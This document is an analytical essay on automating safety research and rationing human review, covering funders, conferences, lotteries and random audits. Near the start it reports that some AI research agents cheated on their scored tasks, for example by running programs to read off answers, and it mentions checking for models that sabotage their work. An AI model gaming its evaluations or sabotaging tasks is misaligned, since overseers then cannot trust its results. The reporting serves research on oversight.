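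AI agents have done much better at safety research that a computer can score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if the strong model reached its full potential. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

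The agents' best method also worked on two subjects they had not used to develop it, mathematics and, less well, programming. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the improvement was not statistically significant. Some agents also cheated. One that had to predict whether programs were correct ran them and read off the answer, and the researchers disqualified it.

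A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy. For every fault, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers proposed any. The comparison was uneven, as Chen et al. acknowledge. The agents could test and revise their ideas, and their result was the best of about 150 attempts, whereas the researchers had to submit their ideas untested.

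Chen and colleagues respond to AISI's argument by pointing out that in their study a benchmark, rather than fallible human judgement, decides whether a method works. That is an advantage, but people still have to choose the benchmarks and make sure they are good enough. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. Yet for five of the ten faults, the winning method lowered the model's score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points. It passed because the test was too small to distinguish a drop of that size from chance.

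The study found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and none of the flagged attempts became a reported method. But Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, made the final decision on what counted as cheating, so the true rate could be higher.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research without a clear test, the kind that worries AISI's researchers. It remains unclear how much safety research people can turn into reliable benchmarks. Anthropic expects that the main bottleneck could move from producing ideas to evaluating them. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at ICML 2026, similarly argues that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity.

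### Which checks on an AI reviewer are informative?

When AI does the reading, people can check the AI instead. This could save a lot of work, because the number of checks depends on how precisely people need to know the AI's error rate and hardly at all on the number of cases. Suppose people spend two hours checking each verdict in a random sample and find no serious errors. The table shows the highest serious error rate still plausible at 95% confidence, and how many errors that would mean among AAAI's 22,977 papers.

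| Checks that found no error | Hours of checking | Highest plausible error rate | Possible errors in 22,977 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 9.5% | 2,200 |
| 100 | 200 | 3.0% | 680 |
| 300 | 600 | 1.0% | 230 |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 0.1% | 23 |

For a conference, the benefit would easily justify 600 hours of work. The same effort would be much less reassuring to a company looking for the one transcript in 10,000 where a model sabotaged its work, because a random sample would probably miss that transcript.

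The sample has to include cases that the AI passed without comment and cases on which several AI reviewers agreed, because shared mistakes go unnoticed there. People should also reach their own verdict before they see the AI's, since its suggestions can mislead them, as happened in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

Checking against cases with known answers makes good use of scarce time, because nobody has to work out afterwards who was right. Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers and counted how many their system found, though planted errors include only the kinds of mistakes somebody thought of. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share. METR asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 agent actions and used them to test its reconstructed timeline. For safety research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using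 problems that people solved after the AI's training data ended.

People need to repeat these checks whenever they change the AI model, and again if authors start writing to please it.

Checking is of little use when the checkers can't recognise the right answer. If the checkers and the AI share a false assumption, a thousand checks will only show that they agree with each other. A company that depends on such an assumption would probably learn more by having a few experts spend several months testing it than by having many people approve hundreds of AI-written papers.

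## Which ways of rationing review do the least damage?

An organisation short of reviewer time can admit fewer cases, spend less time on some of them, leave close decisions to chance or find more reviewers. We can compare these remedies by how many hours each one saves, how many good cases it loses and who bears the loss. Most of the evidence comes from science funders and conferences, which have recently tried several of these remedies.

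### Limiting who may apply

The European Research Council already barred many rejected applicants from reapplying for a year or two, and on 16 April 2026 it announced that each ban would last a year longer. In *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, its president, Leptin (2026), wrote that panels had worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, and that asking people to wait until their ideas were ready had not reduced applications enough. Under the new rules, anyone who got a C at the first stage in 2024, 2025 or 2026 could not apply in 2027, and neither could anyone who got a B in 2025 or 2026 (Times Higher Education, *‘Painful measures’ to limit resubmissions needed, says ERC head*, 2026).

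More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting the European Research Council's (ERC) new rules, according to Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures*. People who applied in 2024 could not have known that a poor grade would bar them from applying in 2027. On 29 April the ERC (2026) restored the old rules for most of its grants and kept tighter ones only for Synergy grants, which go to teams. It has not settled the rules for 2028.

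A ban on reapplying saves reviewers time by excluding people whose work a panel has already judged, but the NeurIPS experiments showed that a second panel might judge the same work differently. The scientists who protested mainly wanted shorter first-stage proposals, which would reduce the reading and keep everyone eligible.

ICLR limited submissions to its 2027 conference without first judging the people it restricted. Each author may submit only one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer, and nobody may appear on more than 20 papers. The ICLR chairs reported that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no reviewer among their authors. They rejected a quarter of these before full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, although many were excellent. About 40% of the papers without a reviewer came from authors who submitted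 more than one of them. If those authors had two each, the new limit would have blocked about 4% of all submissions. The 20-paper cap would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors. The chairs acknowledged that the rules could tempt qualified reviewers to trade in "gift authorships" on papers they didn't work on.

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. Submissions doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, and led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. From 1 October, arXiv let each person submit only two papers a month while it worked out a longer-term policy. October still set a new record of 42,152 submissions, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports.

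One month is too short to judge the cap. October has an extra day, so submissions per day rose by only about 1%, and they might have risen faster without the cap. The cap is easy to avoid because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record, and notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit. If a moderator rejects a paper by mistake, the submitter can therefore lose half of their monthly allowance.

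### Why entry limits save so little

In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov and colleagues tested several limits in their simulation of NeurIPS, where every paper gets three two-hour reviews. They had fitted the simulation to the two NeurIPS experiments, and it also matched the overlap between the two committees' accepted papers, which they had not used in the fitting.

| Rule | Reviewing hours per paper written | Share of the top 3% of papers accepted | Newest authors' share of blocked papers |
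|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6.0 | 91% | – |
| ICLR's limit on papers without a reviewer | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| At least one author must have a past acceptance | 5.4 | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |
| Staged review with no limit | 3.4 | 99% | – |

ICLR's limit saves only about 4% of the hours because most papers have an author with a past acceptance. Newcomers make up 29% of the authors in the simulation but lead 76% of the papers that the limit blocks. The blocked papers are about as good as the rest. After three rounds, authors with a past acceptance are only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than authors without one, because the reviews that led to those acceptances were so noisy.

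The simulation assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else. ICLR's figures suggest that papers with no reviewer among their authors are weaker on average, so its limit may exclude fewer good papers than the simulation implies. The limit would still save few reviewing hours unless such papers became much more common, as the chairs expect them to.

### Reading in stages

Arbuzov and colleagues would leave submission open and give full reviews only to papers with a good chance of acceptance. Their design works as follows for every 1,000 submissions:

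1. An AI system checks whether each paper is clearly written and free of basic errors of reasoning, and turns back 200.
2. The AI drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, and the authors correct it. Every submission also supplies one of its authors as a reader. Readers put summaries in order of quality, ten at a time, which takes about an hour. Twenty readers rank each summary.
3. The 300 papers with the best rankings get three full reviews each. The reviewers check whether the paper delivers what its summary promises. The conference then combines both sets of judgements and accepts 245 papers.

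This takes 1,600 hours of ranking and 1,800 hours of full review, a little over half of the 6,000 hours that a conference would need under the present system. The total is about 3,800 hours if we include the half-hour that authors spend on each summary. A paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% has a 95.5% chance of acceptance, compared with 74% now. For a paper in the bottom half, the chance falls from 5% to 0.3%.

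Nobody has measured how accurate the new stages would be. The main simulation assumes that six minutes with a summary is as informative as two hours with the full paper, so twenty rankings are much better than three reviews. If the rankings were three times as noisy, the 95.5% would fall to 85.8%, which is still better than under the current system.

But the rankings could be noisier than that. In the earlier example of hurried reviewers, noise variance was inversely proportional to reading time. If that holds here, a six-minute ranking would have 20 times the noise variance of a two-hour review, and all 20 rankings together would be only as accurate as one review. About two-thirds of papers between the top 3% and the top 10% would then reach the final stage, a smaller share than conferences accept now. The true noise level is probably between these two estimates, since people can often recognise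 a weak idea quickly. A conference should test the rankings on a few hundred papers before relying on them.

Authors also lose the written review if their paper doesn't reach the last stage. An idea that is hard to summarise, or that divides its readers, may do worse than a safe one.

The AAAI conference used staged review in 2021. It gave each of 7,133 papers two reviews and rejected the 2,615 for which both reviewers confidently recommended rejection. According to research that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, each of those papers would have had a 2.9% chance of eventual acceptance, so AAAI lost about 76 papers it would otherwise have accepted. If the remaining papers each got four reviews, the conference needed about 18% fewer reviews than if it had given every paper four.

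The evidence from the US National Science Foundation is less clear. Two of its divisions began asking for four-page preliminary proposals in 2012 and turned down about 75% of them. Reviewers' workload fell by 26% in one division and 18% in the other, but it also fell by 24% in comparison programmes that had not made this change.

The Research on Research Institute (2026) is testing whether funders' staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. The predictions don't affect the decisions, so the researchers can compare them with the result of the full review for every proposal.

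### Letting applicants review each other

The ALMA observatory, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, gets about 1,600 proposals a year for observing time. Until 2019, panels of astronomers met to judge them. Since 2021, most teams that apply have had to name a member to rank ten other proposals, and ALMA rejects a team's own proposal if that person doesn't finish.

*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared five years of this system with eight rounds of panels. Applicants disagreed about as much as panel members had before meeting, and discussion had reduced the panels' disagreement only slightly. The two systems favoured broadly similar kinds of proposal, although East Asian applicants did better under the new one. ALMA also began hiding applicants' names from reviewers when it adopted the new system, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two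 changes.

The new system spread the reading over more people without reducing it. ALMA collected 15,931 reviews in 2025, up from 10,702 in 2019, but the number of reviewers grew from 158 to 1,106. The average reviewer wrote about 14 reviews instead of 68, and nobody had to travel to a panel meeting. The number of reviewers also grows automatically with the number of applications. The main drawback seems to be uneven quality, since reviewers rated 10% of the written comments as poor.

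A British trial reached decisions 53% to 65% faster than usual, according to the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*. Agreement rose from 0.4 with three reviewers per proposal to 0.7 with nine, close to the 0.67 that the formula for noisy reviews predicts. However, Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* reports that 66.2% of applicants surveyed strongly doubted that the process would find them appropriate reviewers. The government still plans to use the process in every research council of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, according to the Research on Research Institute's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*.

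Applicants who rank each other's proposals can improve their own chances by ranking rivals low. That matters little when each person ranks ten proposals out of 1,600, but it could matter more for an AI safety fund, which might have only 50 applicants, many of whom know each other. The fund could split applicants into two groups with separate budgets and have each group rank the other's proposals, so that nobody's ranking affects their own chances.

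### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers score every proposal as usual. The funder supports the best, rejects the worst and draws lots among those in between. Some funders have no top group and draw lots among all proposals above a minimum standard. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) lists the Swiss National Science Foundation, New Zealand's Health Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among the funders that use partial lotteries.

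Drawing lots does abandon some judgement, as critics say, and how much depends on how many proposals enter the draw. The table uses the same invented fund as before, which can support 200 of 1,000 proposals. Of the 1,000, 200 are good, and each proposal gets a single two-hour review.

| How the fund chooses 200 proposals | Good proposals funded |
|---|---|
| Take the 200 highest scores | 92 |
| Take the top 100, then draw 100 from the next 200 | 87 |
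| Draw 200 from the top 600 | 58 |
| Draw 200 from all 1,000 | 40 |

A narrow draw loses about five good proposals, while a wide one loses 34. The wide draw does worse even than ranking every proposal after a hurried 36-minute review. That ranking funds about 69 good proposals and takes less than a third of the hours.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) raises the related objection that a lottery among all proposals above a minimum standard can fund one proposal and reject a clearly stronger one. The Swiss foundation mostly avoids this by estimating how uncertain each proposal's rank is and drawing lots only near the funding line (*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, 2021).

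Lotteries can also be very sensitive to small changes in score. Goldberg and colleagues found that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points, because it moved the proposal into or out of the draw. They suggest making the chance rise gradually with the score.

Drawing lots among applications that meet a set standard saves only a modest amount of time. Reviewers still have to read every application, so a panel avoids only the time it would have spent arguing about close cases. A lottery may also attract more applicants. The British Academy used to get about 600 applications a round for its small research grants. After it started drawing lots among all those above its standard in 2022, the number rose to over 1,100, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*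 (2025). Other causes may have contributed, but its assessors now have many more applications to check.

The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because its award holders had become more diverse. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications also rose six points, from 13% to 19%, so the change seems to have come mostly from a shift in who applied. The shift is still a benefit of the lottery if the lottery encouraged them to apply.

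UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025) found that another partial lottery, which the UK's environmental research council introduced in 2023, had little effect on bias. Gaps between groups of applicants were slightly smaller than before, but the differences were within the range of chance, and the draws happened to favour the disadvantaged groups. A lottery also can't correct bias in the scores that decide who enters it. The UK Metascience Unit concluded in 2025 that there was too little evidence to call partial lotteries highly effective.

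Lotteries might also save applicants' time. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) argues that people in a lottery compete only to get into the draw, so they may have less reason to polish a proposal that is already good enough. According to the paper, no known data had tested this.

### More judges for AI safety grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund shows that a funder can find part-time judges. Suppose an AI safety funder gave ten of them separate budgets and let applicants approach all ten. In the example above, a single two-hour review gives a good proposal a 46% chance of funding and a bad one 13.5%. If the judges' errors were independent, a good proposal would have a more than 99% chance of winning over at least one of the ten, but a bad one would have a 77% chance.

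Having judges decide separately therefore suits projects where the worst outcome is wasted money. For a project that could do serious harm, several judges should have to agree.

Poor judges also attract bad applicants. Adda and Ottaviani's study of European grants suggested that people apply more in fields where reviewers disagree more, and in a field as small as AI safety, applicants would quickly learn which judges are poor. A funder could start new judges on small budgets and increase the budgets as their grants turn out well. But the funder would learn only about the projects the new judges funded, so it should also have experienced colleagues check some of their rejections.

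Public reviews could prevent duplicated work. At present, several funders may check the same applicant's references and plans. One $1 million round, run with the funding platform Manifund, offers grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Its organisers have promised to publish every application, review and decision, so a donor with little time could use somebody else's assessment.

Other funders may defer to one mistaken review, as three funders deferred to a fourth in the 2019 post about vetting. Publishing reviews would at least let applicants see and answer the criticism, though some AI safety projects are too sensitive to discuss in public. Funders should also form their own impression before reading anyone else's.

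A funder can also choose a project first and then invite teams to apply to run it. In an ordinary application, the grantmaker has to judge both whether the idea is good and whether the team can carry it out. If each judgment takes an hour, reviewing 20 teams with 20 different ideas takes 40 hours. If all 20 apply to run the same project, reviewing them takes 20 hours, plus the time spent choosing the project. The teams are also easier to compare.

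Choosing a good project can easily take more than the 20 hours this saves, but outsiders can do some of the work. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, pays $10,000 for project proposals that it publishes, including those from people who don't want to run the project. It then helps look for a leader and funders. This may help capable people who are bad at inventing projects, but it doesn't help people whose ideas are too unusual for any funder to think of requesting. Funders should therefore keep some money for open applications.

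### Checking some cases at random

Auditors and incident offices can sensibly start with the cases that look most dangerous. But if they check only those, a developer can learn what triggers a review and be careless about everything else.

Suppose a developer makes 100 claims about a model's safety, and everyone knows which ten the auditor will check. If ten of the other 90 are false, the auditor will find none of them. Checking five of those 90 at random gives a 45% chance of finding at least one false claim.

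The risk of getting caught deters a developer only if the consequences are serious. A 5% chance of a $1 million fine, the most California can seek for a violation, costs $50,000 on average, which is very little for a leading AI company. Bad publicity or a delayed release would probably matter more.

Random checks also show what the usual selection misses, which partly solves the selective labels problem. Arbuzov and colleagues would take 5% of the papers that the AI screens out and send them to the next stage anyway, to see how many should have passed. At the size of NeurIPS, this would take about 600 hours a year, a small fraction of the roughly 80,000 hours the conference would save.

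Random checks work less well when serious cases are rare. In the earlier example of an incident office, staff skimmed 5,000 reports, fully reviewed 375 and found 30 of the 50 early warnings. If they used 37 of those full reviews on randomly chosen reports that the skim had set aside, they would lose about three of the 30 warnings and usually find none of the 20 they had missed.

The office could test the skim using less staff time by mixing 50 old reports of known serious incidents into the pile without telling the staff who skim it. At six minutes each, the old reports would take five hours to skim, and the results would show what share of serious warnings the skim catches, to within about 14 percentage points. This would not deter anyone, and it tests only for kinds of incident that people already recognise, so it is still worth keeping a small random share of reports for full review to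 find other kinds.

### Matching the remedy to the default

| Remedy | Default it suits | Error it mainly reduces | What it costs, and whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry limits | Rejection, if the blocked cases are mostly weak | Mistakes by hurried reviewers | False rejections of newcomers or past applicants |
| Staged review | Rejection | False rejections near the cutoff | No written feedback for authors who miss the final stage |
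| Applicants as reviewers | Rejection, with many applicants | False rejections from unread or hurried cases | Every applicant's time, and some poor reviews |
| Narrow lottery | Rejection, with a fixed number of awards | Few errors, but less time spent on close calls | A few good proposals near the cutoff |
| Separate part-time judges | Rejection, if a bad grant only wastes money | False rejections | More false approvals, at the donor's expense |
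| Public reviews | Rejection, with many funders | False rejections of applicants whom funders don't know | One bad review can hurt an applicant everywhere |
| Projects chosen by the funder | Rejection | False rejections of good teams without a good idea | Less room for people with unusual ideas |
| Checking the riskiest cases first | Approval or no action | False approvals of cases that look dangerous | Harm to the public from cases that look safe |
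| Random share of checks | Approval or no action | False approvals that the usual selection misses | Fewer checks on the riskiest cases |
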